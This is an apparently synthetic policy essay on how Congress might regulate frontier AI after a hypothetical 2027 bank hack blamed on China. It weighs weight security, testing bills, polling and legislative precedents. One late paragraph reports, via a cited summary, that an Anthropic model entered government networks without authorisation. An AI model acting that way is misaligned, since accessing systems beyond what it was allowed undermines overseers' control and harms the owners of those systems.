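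None of the best-known AI bills is mainly about protecting model weights, so sponsors would need to do some drafting. A short provision could require an agency to set a security standard within 90 days and forbid companies to train or store models above a certain size without meeting it. The defence bill is the natural place for this, since the Pentagon already sets security rules for its contractors.

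Developers would probably accept a requirement to protect model weights but dispute how strict it should be. Strict protection slows research, because fewer employees can work with the weights and fewer computers can connect to them. The drafters would also need an exception for open-weight models. A company can't guard weights that it means to publish, so a law without the exception would ban American open-weight releases while Congress is trying to promote them as competitors to China's.

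### Testing, licensing and a halt

Hashim and colleagues compared three testing bills that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. American frontier developers would bear nearly all the cost.

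None of these texts is short, and they leave unresolved the dispute over whether federal law should override state laws. The three bills would keep stronger state rules, but a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That dispute helped defeat the privacy bill in 2024 and could delay any of these proposals.

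Congress moved slowly even when alarm about AI was high. In September 2026, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The White House preferred commitments to statutes. In September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Officials were more involved than these commitments suggest, and Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would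 in effect make the administration's current approach official. If so, Trump might object less to testing than to a law that hands the power to his successor.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, too late for an emergency, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. Congress could take that power from the draft and pass it on its own. This would be the quickest way to give officials real authority over American models, but also the easiest to abuse, because officials would decide what to halt before the standards were in place.

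A general halt to frontier training would be harder to pass. Developers, their investors, cloud companies and chip makers would all lose money, and all could lobby against it. The closest thing to a draft is a clause in the SAFE AI Act that would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. No must-pass bill seems suited to carrying a halt, and a president who wants to beat China would almost certainly veto it.

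### What the polls of 2026 suggest

Americans wanted tighter rules before any such crisis. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a separate September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

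In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. More than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

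*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split when asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump's voters, prioritized keeping the lead over China and others.

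This is the closest thing to a test of foreign-threat framing on AI, and it suggests that a halt would struggle to win public support. Guarding model weights or checking cloud customers wouldn't require giving up the lead, so the same voters could easily support both measures. But these polls measured opinion on general questions in calm conditions, and opinion could shift after an attack, as it did over TikTok in calmer times.

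### One attack, three explanations

Suppose that in April 2027 hackers shut down payments at several large American banks for four days, and the FBI blames Chinese intelligence. The damage is the same in each version of this scenario, but the hackers use a different tool.

In the table, "likely" means a measure has more than a 50% chance of becoming law within 100 days of the FBI's announcement. "Possible" means a 10% to 50% chance, and "unlikely" means less than 10%. The ratings are based on judgement rather than a model.

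| Measure | Chinese open-weight model | Stolen American weights | American model rented under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named Chinese apps and models | Likely for apps and government use | Possible | Possible |
| Location checks on chips, if not already law | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Security standards for American weights | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
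| Testing or licensing of frontier models | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| General halt to frontier training | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

One possible crisis is an attack on the United States by hackers using a Chinese open-weight model. Something similar has already happened in South Korea, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks with a Chinese-made tool for probing computer security that ran on a DeepSeek model. The foreword to the joint report calls this an early warning, so some members of Congress would treat an attack on the United States as proof that they had been right.

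Congress would probably ban specific Chinese apps by name, remove the Chinese model involved from government systems, and perhaps extend the ban to banks and power companies. American developers would benefit. They could offer to defend the banks, and their supporters would ask for money to build cheaper American models.

A ban on American use of the model would not have stopped the attack, though. The hackers would already have a copy in another country, and Airbnb's customer service has no connection to them. Funding the banks' defences and sharing threat information faster would help more, and the committees recommended both kinds of work. Congress might pass these measures with the ban.

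**The hackers used stolen American weights.** In this scenario, a Chinese agency has copied a frontier model from an American developer's servers, and people would ask how the developer let it happen. Members of Congress who resist regulation could vote for security standards as a way to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, and the administration would have the same reason to agree. Developers would probably then have to report break-ins and vet staff with access to weights.

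Chip controls would also gain support, because running a large stolen model at scale takes many advanced chips. But no law could undo the theft, since the thief would still have a copy of the model's weights.

Congress could forbid a developer to train a more capable model until inspectors had certified the developer's security. This is the only plausible way a law framed as a response to a foreign threat could lead to anything like a halt in AI development. Supporters would present the rule as protection against China, but a company that could not pass the inspection would have to pause training more capable models until it did. The pause might last only months, but it would bind the strongest American developers first.

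**Hackers could rent an American model under a false name.** They could set up a shell company in Singapore, pay with an ordinary card and ask the model for help in small steps that look harmless. Chinese developers have already used fake accounts to copy American models, so this scenario is plausible.

Identity checks would be the obvious response, and Congress would have to decide who must carry them out. The 2021 order covers companies that rent out computing infrastructure. It may not cover a developer that sells access to its own model, which is what the hackers bought here. Checking every user would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, so Congress would more likely limit the requirement to heavy users and to models with strong hacking abilities. A shell company with real documents might still pass the checks.

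Testing would also look more attractive, because the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with the attack. But the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would probably not apply, because they cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, and the hackers intended this attack.

### The first law might not fit the facts

Investigators might need months to find out which explanation is true, and Congress might not wait. The best-known precedent is the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad surveillance law:

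11 September to 26 October 2001 = 45 days from the attacks to signature

Congress could move so fast partly because the Justice Department had wanted several of the powers for years. Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes the general pattern. Advocates develop proposals long before anyone will listen, wait for an event that opens a "policy window", and then present their proposal as the answer to that event. The window soon closes, usually before an unfinished proposal can be made ready.

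This suggests that the first AI law after an attack would draw on drafts already written by then, whatever the hackers used. In December 2026 those drafts deal with chips, government use of Chinese models, and testing. They don't cover securing model weights, which is where a theft would create the most demand for a law. A sponsor preparing for a theft would do well to have government lawyers check a draft beforehand, as the TikTok bill's sponsors did.

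In 2001, Congress also set some of the surveillance powers to expire in December 2005. An expiration date can win over doubtful members, and an emergency AI law could include one. It is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent in 2006.

The president might act before Congress. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the legal powers officials already have, including export controls and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. A quick order could calm the public and leave Congress with less reason to hurry. But an emergency order banning Chinese models would probably run into the exception for informational materials that defeated the TikTok order in 2020, so Congress would still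 have a role in such a ban.

### Would blaming China restrain American developers or help them?

People who follow these debates disagree about which policies foreign-threat framing encourages. Some think it leads to limits on rivals and support for American companies. Trump used it that way in September, when he played down worries about AI by arguing that the United States must beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). The two senior House Republicans whose appeal The Jerusalem Post covered wanted him to back low-cost American models because China's dominance threatened economic security. Even in their investigation of Airbnb and DoorDash, the committees asked whether American strategy gave companies a cheap alternative to Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to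 Chinese AI Models* (2026)).

Some scholars worry about the same tendency. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation between countries harder. On this view, it would be especially hard to persuade Congress to show restraint after an attack blamed on China.

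Others expect measures against a foreign threat to restrict American companies too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories were handing their secrets to China through lax security, and predicted that the government would eventually take charge of the most advanced work. Moolenaar criticized Microsoft over its talks with ByteDance, saying that leading American companies should not be "playing both sides of the U.S-China AI race" and pointing out that Microsoft has crucial contracts with the Pentagon (House Select Committee on China). The TikTok law is a precedent for restricting American companies, since its prohibitions and penalties apply to Apple, Google and Oracle.

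The TikTok law is a narrow precedent because it restricted whom American companies could serve without regulating their own products. The chip bills would likewise restrict whom Nvidia can sell to, and Moolenaar's complaint was also about a customer. Foreign-threat framing seems well suited to rules about whom an American company sells to, whom it gives access to and what it must secure. It seems poorly suited to limits on how powerful a model the company may build, because opponents can object that China will not observe them.

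The strictest recent pressure on American developers had causes other than a foreign state. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of two other reports, one of Anthropic's models entered government networks without authorisation, and the White House then required AI companies to report security incidents from October 2026, though it had not specified any penalties. If that account is right, a reluctant administration acted within weeks of an incident involving an American company's own model, with no foreign state to blame.

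Supporters of testing therefore take a risk if they rely on the threat from China to pass a bill. The threat might win Republican votes, and probably would if the crisis involved theft. But it would also give developers their best argument for a weaker bill, and members who voted for testing to beat China could later vote to suspend it for the same reason.
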